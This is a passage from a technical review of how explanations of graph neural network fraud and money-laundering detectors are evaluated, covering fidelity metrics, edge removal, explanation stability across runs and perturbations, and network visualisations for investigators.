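Some GNNs require an undirected graph, so their developers discard the direction of every edge before training. In payment data this makes a fan-in and a fan-out look identical, unless the account data records the direction. Pousette and Rosendal used an undirected graph but kept separate totals for money in and money out.

Sun and colleagues tested how losing edge direction affects explanations. They built toy graphs called DiLink, which join two networks by one-way or two-way edges, and prepared the data both without directions and with a method that keeps them. On the version of DiLink with planted patterns, keeping directions raised GNNExplainer's AUC from 0.793 to 0.914 and PGExplainer's from 0.778 to 0.905. On BA-Shapes, where direction carries no information, GNNExplainer's score barely changed, from 0.925 to 0.926.

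They also prove that the best explanation of a given size in the undirected graph never carries more information about the label than the best one in the directed graph. This is unsurprising, since removing edge directions can lose information but cannot add any.

Each way of preparing the data also produces a different trained GNN, so some of the gain may come from a model that learned the planted pattern better, not from a better explanation of the same model. Sun and colleagues also did not run a test on payments, and their example of tracing money from a flagged account is only an illustration. Still, a bank loses little by keeping edge directions, and an investigator needs them anyway to follow the money.

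### Simulated launderers are easier to catch

Good results on planted patterns may not carry over to real laundering. *Network Analytics for Anti-Money Laundering* (2024) compared detection methods on synthetic data and on Elliptic, a set of real Bitcoin transactions. The methods did well on the synthetic data, but illicit activity in the real data appeared to be heavily camouflaged, and the review warns that synthetic tests can give overly optimistic results. The comparison used only two datasets and tested detection, not explanations. But explanations depend on what the model has learned, so if the laundering rings in its training data are unrealistically tidy, the explanation diagrams will probably be too.

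In *Tide*, van den Beukel, Rožanec and Varbanescu (2026) argue that existing data generators focus on the shape of a laundering scheme and don't give users precise control over when its payments occur. Their generator plants patterns defined by both shape and timing, such as bursts of cash deposits that several people make at almost the same time. It could support a harder test, in which laundering and ordinary business payments have the same shape and differ only in timing. In that test, a method that outputs only edge scores could highlight the right payments without showing that their timing made them suspicious.

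Simulators also let researchers remove a planted pattern and see whether the alert disappears. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) uses AMLSim to run stress tests of this kind on a language model that reviews alerts. Applied to a GNN, the method would test whether the prediction depended on the ring, which ring overlap does not establish. The simulator would also have to recalculate the account data. If it deleted a fan-out's payments but left the payer's count of outgoing payments unchanged, the model could still detect the fan-out from the count.

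## Experiments that delete or keep the highlighted part

Deleting the highlighted subgraph, or keeping only that subgraph, and then running the model again tests whether the prediction depended on it. This test is more direct than measuring overlap with a planted laundering ring, which does not show whether the model used the ring. It does not require knowing the right explanation in advance, so a bank can run it on its own model and alerts.

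### Fidelity-plus, fidelity-minus and sparsity

The test produces two scores, which researchers usually report alongside a measure of size:

fidelity-plus = f(G) − f(G without H)

fidelity-minus = f(G) − f(H)

sparsity = 1 − (edges in H) / (edges in G)

G is the receptive field, H is the highlighted subgraph, and f is the model's score for the original prediction. A high fidelity-plus means H is necessary, and a fidelity-minus near zero means H is sufficient. Benchmarks average both scores over many predictions.

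Account T receives money from a merchant and two flagged senders. Its score is 0.9 if at least one edge from a flagged sender is present and 0.1 otherwise.

| Explanation shows | Fidelity-plus | Fidelity-minus | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The merchant | 0 | 0.8 | 0.67 |
| One flagged sender | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Both flagged senders | 0.8 | 0 | 0.33 |
| All three | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

When the explanation shows only one flagged sender, fidelity-minus is 0, so that edge is sufficient for the alert. Fidelity-plus is also 0, so the edge is not necessary. A benchmark that reported only fidelity-plus would rate this explanation no higher than one that shows the merchant. The characterization score in *A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2022), the harmonic mean of fidelity-plus and 1 − fidelity-minus, doesn't separate them either. Both explanations score 0, while one that shows the pair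 of flagged senders scores 0.89.

Showing all three edges also gets 0.89, because neither fidelity score penalises size. *FlowX* (2022) therefore compares explainers only at similar levels of sparsity. Li, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks: An Experimental Survey*, object that the same sparsity can affect nodes differently. Removing half the edges could change the prediction for a node with four links but may not affect a node with a large neighbourhood. They fix how closely the subgraph must reproduce the original probability, then measure how many edges each explainer can leave out.

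### The same word for opposite tests

Papers use the labels "fidelity-plus", "fidelity-minus" and "fidelity" inconsistently. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (2026) gives "sufficiency" as another name for fidelity-plus, which normally measures necessity. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (2022) computes fidelity-plus by adding the top-scoring features to an empty input, and fidelity-minus by removing edges. *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) uses "fidelity" for the keep-only comparison, where lower is better, but the SubgraphX experiments of Yuan and colleagues use it for removal, where higher is better. Shahbazi and colleagues use it for a match with the real laundering structure, which involves no deletion.

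A vendor's claim of "fidelity 0.05" could therefore describe an excellent explanation or a useless one. The buyer also needs to know whether fidelity measures changes in probability or in the predicted label. If deleting the highlighted edges cuts the predicted probability from 0.9 to 0.6 and the alert threshold is 0.5, fidelity-plus is 0.3 by probability and 0 by label.

### Two ways to remove an edge

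Software can delete an edge from the graph, or it can leave the edge in place and set its message to zero. Account M's value is the average of its neighbours' values, minus 0.2 for its own data. Deleting R's edge raises the average from 0.60 to 0.85 and M's value from 0.40 to 0.65. Silencing R's message lowers them to 0.57 and 0.37, because R still counts as a zero in the average. An explanation that shows only P and Q therefore has a fidelity-minus of −0.25 under deletion and 0.03 under silencing. Treating lower scores as better would reward the −0.25, even though P and Q alone overstate the alert. Taking the absolute value avoids this.

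Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, measured how often the choice between deleting and silencing an edge matters. They ranked edges with two versions of integrated gradients, one built for deletion and one for silencing, and tested both rankings with both operations. The comparison covered 11 combinations of dataset and model, using GCNs, which scale each message by the number of links at both ends, and GATv2s, which use attention. In 10 of the 11, the gap between the two rankings' scores depended on the operation used for testing. In nine, each ranking scored better than the other under the operation it was built for. A third design, GIN, adds up the messages without scaling them, and its deletion and silencing results agreed to within 0.00001, as the paper's theory predicted.

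GNNExplainer in PyTorch Geometric learns its mask by scaling down the messages passed along edges, so a validator who then deletes edges is testing the mask with a different operation from the one used to learn it. When Di Mauro and colleagues scored the same GNNExplainer rankings both ways, the results differed in seven of the 11 combinations. Neither operation is right for every question. Deletion suits "what if this payment had not happened?" because it also updates everything the model calculates from the number of links.

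### Graphs the model has never seen

The main objection to deletion tests is that a graph with pieces cut out is unlike the training data. Suppose an explanation keeps two of the 3,000 payments that a supermarket received. The model has never processed a supermarket with only two payments, so its score may change simply because the graph is unusual. The new score therefore doesn't show whether the two payments mattered in the original graph. Replacing data with zeros has the same problem. Yuan and colleagues set the data of removed nodes to zero because deleting the nodes would change the graph too much, but an account that is 0 days old with a balance of 0 is unlikely to be neutral to a fraud detector.

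*GInX-Eval* (Amara, El-Assady and Ying, 2023) gives evidence of this problem on graphs with known correct explanations. It compares the correct explanation with a random one and with an "inverse" one that highlights every edge except the correct ones. When fidelity was measured by keeping only the highlighted edges, the inverse explanation scored far above the others on MNISTbin, which contains handwritten digits converted to graphs, and the random explanation scored highest on BA-2Motifs, which contains artificial graphs. Size probably accounts for part of this. The correct explanation covers about 24% of the edges in MNISTbin, so the inverse one keeps the other 76% and preserves more of the prediction.

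A removal test on another artificial dataset, BA-HouseGrid, gives cleaner evidence. Accuracy fell when uninformative edges were removed first, although their removal should have left it unchanged. After further training on graphs with the same edges missing, the model no longer lost accuracy. The earlier drop must have come from the unfamiliar graphs rather than from lost information.

### GInX-Eval: retraining on what is left

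GInX-Eval uses further training to test explainers. The tester runs an explainer on every graph, removes the top-scoring 10% of edges, trains the existing model further on the reduced training graphs and measures its accuracy on the reduced test graphs. The tester repeats this for 20%, 30% and so on up to 90%. The score at each level is 1 − accuracy, so an explainer gets a high score when the edges it ranks highest carry the most information.

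Amara and colleagues tested 12 explainers on the three datasets above and three sets of molecules. Removing edges at random took out more informative edges than removing those picked by integrated gradients, Grad-CAM (another gradient method), Occlusion (which scores by removal), PGExplainer or RCExplainer. GNNExplainer, PGM-Explainer and GSAT did better, though the paper describes them only as competitive with random removal and with the correct explanation. PGExplainer's performance depended on how much was removed, and at cuts of 10–30% it beat the gradient methods on most datasets.

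Finding that an explainer does no better than random is a weaker criticism here than it appears, because the correct explanation often did little better than random too. On every dataset with a known answer except Benzene, one of the sets of molecules, removing random edges reduced accuracy about as much as removing the correct ones. Informative edges tend to work together, so losing a few at random can spoil the whole pattern. Some models also barely needed the edges. On MUTAG, a set of molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations, accuracy was still 85% after half the edges were removed at random. Where the test barely separates the correct explanation from a random one, it gives little basis for judging the explainers in between.

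Retraining also changes what the test measures. Suppose a bank's detector relies on one of two flagged senders and ignores the other. If the tester removes the edge from the first sender, the retrained model can learn to use the edge from the second. Accuracy stays the same, and an explanation that correctly identified the original model's evidence gets no credit. GInX-Eval measures how much information about the true label remains in the data, which is useful for choosing data but doesn't validate the model that raised the alerts. Accuracy would also be a poor measure for laundering, since a model that never raised an alert would be right more than 99% of the time.

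### Opposite rankings without retraining

Nerini and colleagues kept the original model and reached almost the opposite conclusion. Their measure, pertinence, compares deletions made in the explainer's order with deletions made in random order. It is the share of steps at which the explainer's order has lowered the model's output further than the random order has, and they treat 0.5 as the score of a random ranking.

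| Explainer | Edge pertinence, node classification |
|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.87 |
| Gradient multiplied by input | 0.86 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.54 |
| GraphMask | 0.43 |

GNNExplainer, the best-known explainer for GNNs, ranked edges little better than chance, scoring between 0.48 and 0.60 across all four kinds of task. It did much better on input data, scoring 0.90 for node classification.

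The scoring rule makes some of these results look worse than they are, because it counts ties as failures. In T's case, the best possible ranking puts the two flagged edges first. Deleting the first edge changes nothing, but neither does deleting a random edge, so that step counts as a failure. Deleting the second cancels the alert and beats a random order two times out of three. This ranking therefore scores 0.33, below the supposed chance level. But the gradient methods were scored by the same rule on the same predictions and got above 0.8, so ties are unlikely to explain all of GNNExplainer's deficit.

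The two benchmarks used different datasets and measured different things. Integrated gradients track how the existing model reacts to changes in its input, including strange graphs, and they score well on pertinence because it measures those reactions. GInX-Eval removes the reactions to strange graphs by retraining the model. A validator responsible for a particular model should give more weight to pertinence, while remembering that strange graphs may have inflated the scores.

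Results conflict even between tests that leave the model unchanged. GraphMask, which learns which messages a GNN can do without, came last in the table above, and Nerini and colleagues advise against using it. But Li and colleagues found that it beat GNNExplainer and PGExplainer on three citation networks, one of which, Cora, appears in both studies. In an older survey, Yuan and colleagues found that most explainers beat random choice on fidelity and took this as a sign that the measure worked, which assumes that the explainers were good.

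### Robust fidelity: removing a random tenth

*Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2023) avoids retraining by making smaller cuts. For fidelity-plus, it removes each highlighted edge with a probability of 10% instead of removing them all. For fidelity-minus, it keeps the whole highlighted part, and keeps each other edge with a probability of 90%. It averages the results over 50 random samples, all of which stay close to the original graph.

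Researchers tested fidelity-plus on correct explanations from four datasets, which they corrupted to varying degrees by removing correct edges and adding wrong ones. If the measure works well, its score should fall steadily as the number of errors rises, giving a rank correlation of −1 between the two.

| Dataset | GCN, ordinary | GCN, robust | GIN, ordinary | GIN, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-Cycles | 0.23 | −0.99 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
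| Tree-Grid | 0.10 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| BA-2Motifs | −0.92 | −1.00 | −0.84 | −1.00 |
| MUTAG | −0.19 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

Ordinary fidelity-plus had the wrong sign in four of the eight cases, while the robust version was almost perfect in seven. In the eighth, Tree-Grid with a GIN, both versions ranked the explanations exactly backwards. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the GIN generalised poorly on that task. A bank could not detect such a reversal on its own alerts, because it would need to know the correct explanations.

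The experiment also assumes that the models relied on the planted patterns and not on a shortcut. The comparison used artificially spoiled explanations, so it doesn't show which real explainers are best.

Small cuts can miss redundant evidence. T's alert disappears only if a sample removes both flagged edges, which happens 1% of the time, so the pair's fidelity-plus drops from 0.8 to 0.008. With 50 independent samples, there is a 61% chance that none removes both edges and the pair scores exactly zero, like the merchant. Robust fidelity measures how sensitive the model is near the original graph, and it can miss the same evidence that single removals miss. Larger cuts would reveal the redundancy but bring back the unfamiliar graphs. Robust fidelity doesn't solve the problem of size either, because highlighting the entire graph still gets the best score.

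A follow-up, *F-Fidelity* (2024), ranked deliberately degraded explainers more accurately than earlier measures did, but its main tests used images, time series and text.

### Judging explanations by performance on new data

In February 2026, Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026), in *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, proposed using unfamiliar data as the test itself. If an explanation has found the real cause of a label, they argue, a model that concentrates on that cause should cope better when other things change. Their Explanation-Generalization Score is:

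EGS = (guided accuracy − ordinary accuracy) / ordinary accuracy × 100%

The explainer first marks the top 30% of nodes in each graph. The software then finds the most common connected pattern among the marked nodes and marks every copy of it in the data. A new GNN is trained with a penalty for reacting to unmarked nodes. The original and new GNNs are both tested on graphs that differ from the training data, such as heavier molecules, using an accuracy measure that gives each class equal weight. EGS is the relative gain in accuracy, so a rise from 80% to 84% would be an EGS of 5%.

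The study trained 11,200 models on two artificial datasets and two sets of molecules, using four GNN designs and eight explainers. With the correct explanations and an attention-based GNN, the main results ranged from 0.01% to 10.58%. On MUTAG, one of the molecule sets, most explainers scored above zero but well below the correct explanations, and gradient multiplied by input scored below zero in two of the four settings. With a GIN, even the correct explanations lowered accuracy in two settings on the other set of molecules.

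On TRIANGLE, where the pattern to find is a triangle, many explainers scored exactly zero because of the procedure, so these scores are little evidence of how good the explainers are. The most common pattern was often a chain of three nodes, which occurs almost everywhere, so the software marked every node and the guided training became ordinary training.

The reporting also favours positive results. For each training group, Zhang and colleagues tested on three other groups and reported the highest score. If guidance had no effect and each result was independently equally likely to be positive or negative, the highest of the three would still be positive seven times out of eight.

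EGS measures whether a pattern predicts the label reliably in the world, so it can give a low score to a faithful explanation of a bad model. If a fraud detector relied on payment amounts, a new model guided by a faithful explanation would fail when the amounts changed. A bank could use that low score as a warning about the pattern, which is valuable because launderers change their methods. But EGS scores a pattern pooled from many graphs, so it can't confirm the explanation of any single alert.

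### Tests on financial graphs

The evidence from fraud, laundering and credit graphs is very thin. Nguyen and colleagues report something close to a keep-only test on Bitcoin data, but only for one wallet. Its fraud probability was 0.84 on the full graph, 0.891 with the top ten edges and 0.96 with the top six, so fidelity-minus was −0.05 and −0.12. A lower score is not always better, since the six-edge diagram scores lower but its probability is further from the model's output on the full graph. The ten-edge diagram is a closer match, but this shows little without a comparison against random edges.

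The benchmark by Nerini and colleagues has the closest ties to the industry, but its named datasets cover citations, GitHub, film ratings and artificial house patterns, not payments. They warn that pertinence may not carry over to other data, and recommend checking it on 50 to 100 cases at first and on at least 200 before using an explainer in production.

As with simulated data, a bank that follows this advice has to update the payment counts in the account data after each deletion. Otherwise fidelity-plus may be low even though the payments caused the alert.

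## Whether the scores repeat across runs and small changes

A deletion test scores one explanation, but the same explainer may return a different one the next time it runs. Suppose an investigator closes an alert in March and files the explainer's diagram. In October an auditor runs the explainer again and gets three accounts that aren't in the file. The auditor can't tell whether someone altered the file, the bank retrained the model, or the explainer started from different random numbers. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* lists repeatability among the qualities of a good explanation, and supervisors also worry about unstable explanations.

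### Where the variation comes from

GNNExplainer's random starting weights matter most when the evidence is redundant. For account T's alert, they determine which of the two flagged senders the mask keeps, so two runs disagree half the time. A fixed random seed would give the same diagram every time, but the choice between the senders would still be arbitrary.

Neighbour sampling can change the diagram even if the explainer itself has no randomness. Suppose a shop received 3,000 payments and the GNN samples 100 of them, as in the work by Altman's team. Two independent samples would share only about three payments on average. The explainer can score only what is in the sample, so the two diagrams could have almost nothing in common.

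Retraining changes the model itself. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) compared retraining the model with rerunning the explainer, using non-graph models of students in online courses. Five explainer runs on one model gave similar scores for each input field, while five models trained with different seeds gave very different ones. The study used a counterfactual explainer, and GNNExplainer varies much more between runs.

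### Repeat runs on an unchanged model

In *GNNX-BENCH*, Kosan, Verma and colleagues (2023) ran each explainer on the same GNN with three random seeds and compared the ten highest-scoring edges by Jaccard overlap. An overlap of 0.18 means that two sets of ten share about three edges, and 0.80 means they share about nine.

The table includes a rough estimate for two random choices of ten edges, based on the average size of the graphs.

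| Dataset | Edges per graph | Random choice | GNNExplainer | PGExplainer | RCExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB-B | 97 | 0.05 | 0.18–0.19 | 0.67–0.76 | 0.70–0.75 |
| Proteins | 73 | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.38–0.51 | 0.85–0.91 |
| NCI1 | 32 | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.55–0.64 | 0.71–0.94 |
| Mutagenicity | 31 | 0.19 | 0.46–0.47 | 0.62–0.75 | 0.71–0.75 |
| Mutag | 20 | 0.34 | 0.57–0.58 | 0.50–0.54 | 0.86–0.92 |
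| AIDS | 16 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.82–0.88 | 0.95–0.97 |

GNNExplainer's scores were more consistent than chance would predict, but consistency was highest on graphs so small that ten edges made up most of the graph. It was lowest on the largest graphs, so the scores may also be inconsistent on large payment networks.

RCExplainer was the most stable overall. It uses decision boundaries that the GNN applies to many similar graphs, because an explanation fitted to a single graph can easily fit noise (Bajaj, Chu and colleagues, 2021, *Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks*). PGExplainer also learns from many graphs. Its scores vary when a bank retrains it with a new seed, but the bank can reproduce them by keeping the trained explainer.

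GNNExplainer selected different edges in different runs, but the selected edges were sufficient for the prediction about equally often. Kosan and colleagues conclude that a graph can have several explanations of similar quality. A single diagram may therefore give a fair account of one reason for an alert but omit others.

Li, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Robust Explainable Graph Neural Networks against Graph Perturbation Attacks*, found even less agreement. They ran GNNExplainer five times on each of five datasets, and two runs differed on average in 37% to 77% of the highlighted edges. They left GNNExplainer out of their main experiments for this reason.

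### The insurance-fraud thesis from Darmstadt

In *Evaluation and Explanation of Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks*, a thesis at Darmstadt University of Applied Sciences, Becher tried to make GNNExplainer more consistent on fraud data. The data formed a graph of 12 million insurance claims, customers and vehicles, joined by 26 million edges. GNNExplainer adjusts all the edge weights together, so runs with different random starts can end at different local optima.

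Becher's message-passing version starts with the edges that touch the claim, scores them, drops those below a threshold, and then moves one step further out. It also drops anything no longer connected to the claim, without scoring it. A nearby edge can get a high score for information from further away, because that information has to pass through that edge.

The new version cut the mean variance between runs in the scores of one-hop edges (those that touch the claim) by 35.9% compared with the original GNNExplainer. Variance uses squared differences, so the standard deviation, which is in the same units as the scores, falls by only about 20%. A score that typically varied by 0.10 would still vary by 0.08, enough to move many edges across a cut-off. The poster summarising the thesis doesn't give the number of runs, the number of claims or the original variance, so the percentage doesn't show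 how often a diagram would change.

The figure also leaves out edges further from the claim, where the stepwise method could add instability. If a customer's edge scores just above the threshold in one run and just below it in the next, everything behind that customer disappears from the second diagram. One of Becher's example networks connects two fire-damage claims through policyholders who shared phone numbers and bank details. A path between the claims through both policyholders has three edges, so if each edge independently passed the threshold in 90% of runs, the whole path would appear in only 73%.

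### When the network explains itself

Retraining a self-explaining network can change its edge scores. Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2025) found in *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs* that networks trained on the same data with different random seeds gave inconsistent explanations. The researchers attribute this to weak size penalties, which let unnecessary edges into the explanation. Combining the explanations of several networks helped, but a bank would have to train and maintain all of them.

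The scores can also change without retraining. In *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations*, Tai and colleagues gave each network its own weighted explanation as a new input. Fading some edges changes the messages that reach the others, so the network may score them differently the second time. On artificial graphs with a known answer, mostly unimportant edges changed. Tai's team uses this to correct the scores:

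new score = max(0, (1 − η × change) × first score)

The change is the absolute difference between the two scores. The user sets η, the strength of the correction. With η = 1, an edge that scored 0.8 and then 0.3 drops to 0.4, while an edge that scored 0.7 both times stays at 0.7 and now ranks above it. The correction takes 4–6% more computation and improved the explanations in the team's tests. It's less safe with a strong size penalty, because the scores of important edges then become unstable too.

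### Changing a few edges

A bank's graph also changes between runs, for instance when a late payment arrives or someone corrects a duplicate. Li, Pang and colleagues (*Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile*, 2024) tested the effect of adding or removing two edges. They left the originally highlighted edges in place and used only changes that preserved the predicted label. The table shows the share of highlighted edges that the explainer then replaced, for random changes and for the most damaging changes they found.

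| Dataset | Explainer | Random changes | Most damaging changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product network | GNNExplainer | 21% | 42% |
| Product network | PGExplainer | 8% | 36% |
| Product network | GSAT | 12% | 32% |
| MUTAG molecules | GNNExplainer | 35% | 65% |
| MUTAG molecules | PGExplainer | 45% | 65% |
| MUTAG molecules | GSAT | 26% | 70% |

The molecules have only about 20 edges each, so changing two alters a tenth of the graph. The product network is a better guide to payment data because it is much larger. Random changes are closer to ordinary corrections and late payments. On the product network, they replaced between 8% and 21% of the highlighted edges, though some of GNNExplainer's 21% may be variation between runs.

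*Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire* (Li, Geisler and colleagues, 2024) tested how edge changes affect explanations, using planted patterns as the correct explanations. On a graph of about 300 nodes, PGExplainer's overlap with the correct explanation fell from 64% to 38% after an average of 5.6 carefully chosen edge changes, while only 0.2% of the predicted labels changed. Fifteen random changes left the overlap at 64%. This comparison exaggerates the difference because the random changes could fall anywhere in the graph. The GNN had only two rounds of message passing, so many of the random changes were probably too far away to affect the prediction being explained.

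The experiment also shows that a poor measure of agreement can hide the problem. Cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of scores have the same proportions, was 0.975 after the damaging changes and 0.945 after the random ones. A validator who relied on it would have judged the damaging changes milder than the random ones.

Someone who wanted to mislead investigators could exploit this sensitivity deliberately.

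### A proven limit on the change

Unlike an experiment, a proof can rule out worse changes that nobody tried. *Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire* cites earlier work that proved upper limits on instability for simple gradients, GraphMask and GraphLIME. The 2025 paper by Li and colleagues introduces XGNNCert, which guarantees that a minimum number of highlighted edges will stay highlighted after any change up to a certain size.

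XGNNCert uses a fixed rule to assign every possible edge to one of T groups. For each group, it builds a subgraph from that group's real edges plus all possible edges, real or not, from a random selection of the other groups. The GNN classifies each subgraph, and a majority vote decides the prediction. The explainer then scores the edges in the subgraphs that agree with the majority, and the edges that most often rank near the top form the explanation.

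Changing one real edge alters only one subgraph, so M changes alter at most M. Each altered subgraph can take one vote from the winner and give one to its rival. The prediction is therefore safe if:

votes for the winning label − votes for the runner-up > 2M

For example, if 50 of 70 subgraphs vote for an alert and 20 vote against, the lead is 30, so no set of 14 changes can reverse the prediction. The same reasoning applies to votes for edges. To guarantee that two of six highlighted edges remain in the explanation after M changes, the edge with the second-most votes among the six must lead the fifth-highest edge outside the explanation by more than 2M votes.

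On artificial graphs with about 16 edges, XGNNCert guaranteed that at least two edges of a planted house-shaped pattern would stay highlighted whichever changes were made, up to an average of 6.2 changes. That is a lot of changes, but two edges are only a small part of the pattern. In tests, two damaging changes replaced at most 7.4% of the edges XGNNCert highlighted, compared with 48–84% for V-InfoR, which has no such guarantee.

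The guarantee requires a lot of computation. With T = 70, the explainer has to process up to 70 subgraphs per alert, each with many artificial edges. An ordinary GNN misclassified 35–65% of such subgraphs when T was 30, so the team trained its GNNs on them as well. A bank would also have to train its GNN this way and accept the majority vote as its detector. The guarantee can also make explanations less accurate. On one set of molecules, the share of highlighted edges that were correct fell from 53% with PGExplainer alone to 37% with XGNNCert at T = 70.

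XGNNCert also works only for predictions about a whole graph. For a prediction about one account, every subgraph would have to include that account, and Li and colleagues leave this problem to future work. Banks therefore can't yet use this guarantee for alerts on single accounts or payments.

### A stable explanation can be wrong

An explainer that always highlighted an account's largest payment would get a perfect score on a stability test, because it would return the same result on every run, whatever the model had learned. RCExplainer had the most stable edges in the repeat runs, but it did worse than random choice in GInX-Eval, which retrains the model after deleting edges.

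Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs* that faithfulness is closely tied to whether a network gives the same explanation when it processes the subgraph it highlighted. This link doesn't always hold. In the example by Azzolin and colleagues, the network that highlights a violet node to signal "yes" could highlight it again if given only that node. The explanation would be consistent but would still omit the red and blue nodes that the network had counted.

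Sometimes the explanation should change. If the bank cancels the payment from one of T's flagged senders, T's score stays at 0.9, but the alert now depends entirely on the other sender. That sender's removal score rises from 0 to 0.8 and its Shapley value from 0.4 to 0.8, so an explainer that returned the old scores would be wrong. The model's probability can also change while the label stays the same. In the experiment with 5.6 chosen changes, the probability moved by an average of 14 percentage points, so part of the change in the explanations may have been correct.

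A validator can separate real changes from noise by comparing the difference between two models with the difference between two runs on one model. Kosan and colleagues report both figures for the Proteins dataset. GNNExplainer's overlap was 0.28 both between runs on the same GNN and between GNNs of different designs, so a validator could not tell from its diagrams that the model had changed. RCExplainer's overlap fell from at least 0.85 between runs to about 0.4 between designs, which suggests that the models relied on different edges.

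### What to keep in the file

A validator could ask the bank to store these items with each explanation:

| Item | Use |
|---|---|
| Random seeds for sampling and for the explainer | Repeating the original run |
| Versions of the model, explainer and software, with all settings | Detecting a change in the model or the method |
| The sampled neighbourhood, including account data and edges | Running the explainer on the same input |
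| All edge scores and the cut-off | Finding edges that only just made it into the diagram or just missed it |
| Agreement across repeated runs, and how often each edge appeared | Judging how much the diagram depends on chance |

A bank that used XGNNCert would also have to save the numbers it gave the accounts, because the rule that groups the edges uses those numbers.

The first four items let an auditor reproduce a diagram, but only repeated runs show whether another seed would have given a different one. Three runs are too few to measure this variation well. *Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection* (2026) states that a standard deviation from three seeds indicates only the order of magnitude. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the true standard deviation could plausibly be from half to six times the measured one. With ten runs, the range narrows to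 between 0.7 and 1.8 times.

More runs also help reveal redundant evidence. If each run shows one of T's two flagged senders at random, the chance that every run shows the same sender is 25% with three runs and 0.2% with ten. An investigator who saw that each sender appeared in about half the runs would know to check both.

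## Network pictures and studies with fraud investigators

Investigators usually work from a network drawing rather than a list of edge scores. The drawing's designer decides which accounts to include, how thick to make each line, and what the colours and positions mean. These choices can change an investigator's conclusions even if the explainer returns the same scores on every run.

### Choosing which accounts to draw

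Silva, Aparício and colleagues (2021) report in *GUDIE* that analysts usually have less than five minutes to review an alert. The analysts' first diagram contains only the entities in the case, so they expand the accounts that look interesting, remove the irrelevant ones that appear, and repeat. Drawing everything within two or three steps of the case would not save them this work, because a large merchant links thousands of customers who have nothing else in common.

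GUDIE automates the search. The user writes rules that give every node and edge an interest between 0 and 1, for example according to past alerts, amounts or dates. Each node then sends its neighbours a message equal to its own interest multiplied by that of the connecting edge. In one version, the receiving node updates its interest like this:

new interest = (old interest + mean of incoming messages) / 2

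Suppose a merchant and its ten customers all start with an interest of 1, and an edge has an interest of 0.9 if the purchase was fraudulent and 0.1 if it was legitimate. With one fraudulent purchase, the messages average 0.18 and the merchant's interest becomes 0.59. With four, they average 0.42 and it becomes 0.71. If the diagram includes only nodes with an interest of at least 0.7, the merchant appears in the second case but not the first. Because the formula uses a mean, having more customers doesn't by itself raise a merchant's interest.

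These rules don't use the GNN to select accounts. They pick the ones that the bank's staff would find interesting, which may differ from those in the model's receptive field. The diagram could include a notorious merchant that didn't influence the alert and leave out an ordinary-looking account that did. A designer can reduce this confusion by greying out every account outside the receptive field.

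Silva and colleagues tried GUDIE on five small examples that imitate known banking patterns. They expect it to speed up decisions but left user testing for future work.

### Line thickness, colour and position

In the diagrams that Rao and colleagues drew for eBay, thicker lines mark edges with higher scores. The lines have no arrows, which matters little in a graph that links purchases to cards and addresses, but a diagram of payments would need arrows to show who paid whom.

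Line thickness is useful only if the scores differ. *InteractiveGNNExplainer* (Singh and Mukherjea, 2025) describes a tool that draws high-scoring edges as thick green lines. In one example, a node has four links, scored 0.74, 0.74, 0.74 and 0.73. The tool uses PyTorch Geometric, where a default run of GNNExplainer can barely exceed 0.73, so all four scores are probably at that limit. Lines drawn in proportion to these scores would look identical. Stretching the scale to fill the available range would make the 0.01 gap look decisive, though another run could easily reverse it.

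Colours mean different things in different tools. In *Anti-Money Laundering in Bitcoin*, Weber, Weidele and colleagues (2019) released the Elliptic data with a visual prototype called Chronograph. Each node is a Bitcoin transaction, coloured red if illicit and blue if licit. The unknown transactions, 77% of the data, have no colour. Clicking a transaction turns it orange and its neighbours green. In Singh and Mukherjea's tool, colour shows the model's predicted class. EVA, an older tool for bank transactions, uses red for transactions with an anomaly score above a threshold, according to *Visual Analytics of Anomalous User Behaviors* (2019).

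A red neighbour may therefore be a confirmed criminal or just another account that the model has flagged. An investigator who confuses the two would treat the model's output as independent evidence that the model is right. The eBay diagrams use the true labels of transactions, but some of those labels would not exist yet for a live alert, because cardholders often report fraud late.

Chronograph can show the same transactions twice, once coloured by their actual labels and once by the GNN's predictions. Errors are the nodes whose colour differs between the two views, and several errors close together may indicate a systematic weakness. This comparison suits a validator better than an investigator, who doesn't know the actual label of a new case.

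A node's position can also mislead. Chronograph uses UMAP, which places nodes with similar data close together on a flat map, even if no money passed between them. The user can base the map on the raw transaction data or on the output of the GNN's last layer. Illicit transactions were less scattered on the second map, which suggests that the GNN had learned something they share.

*TaxThemis* (2020) describes two earlier tools: WireVis, which relates accounts to keywords and to patterns of activity over time, and VISFAN, which combines social network analysis with clustering.

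### Replaying payments in order

Hieu argues that a static graph usually leaves an explanation vague and open to conflicting interpretations. Replaying the payments can clarify the order of events.

Chronograph has a slider with 49 time steps, about two weeks apart. It calculates the positions for all steps together, so the user can compare steps. A validator could use it to study step 43, when a dark market closed and every detection method Weber and colleagues tested began to perform poorly.

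However, the slider can't show money moving from one step to the next, because no edges connect different steps. Each of the 49 steps holds transactions that appeared within three hours of each other. Every node is a single transaction, so it appears in only one step.

A bank that records payment dates could build a fuller replay by adding the transfers one at a time, in date order, and running the GNN after each. Account T's score would be 0.1 after the merchant's payment, jump to 0.9 after the first flagged sender's payment, and stay there after the second's. The investigator would see which transfer triggered the alert.

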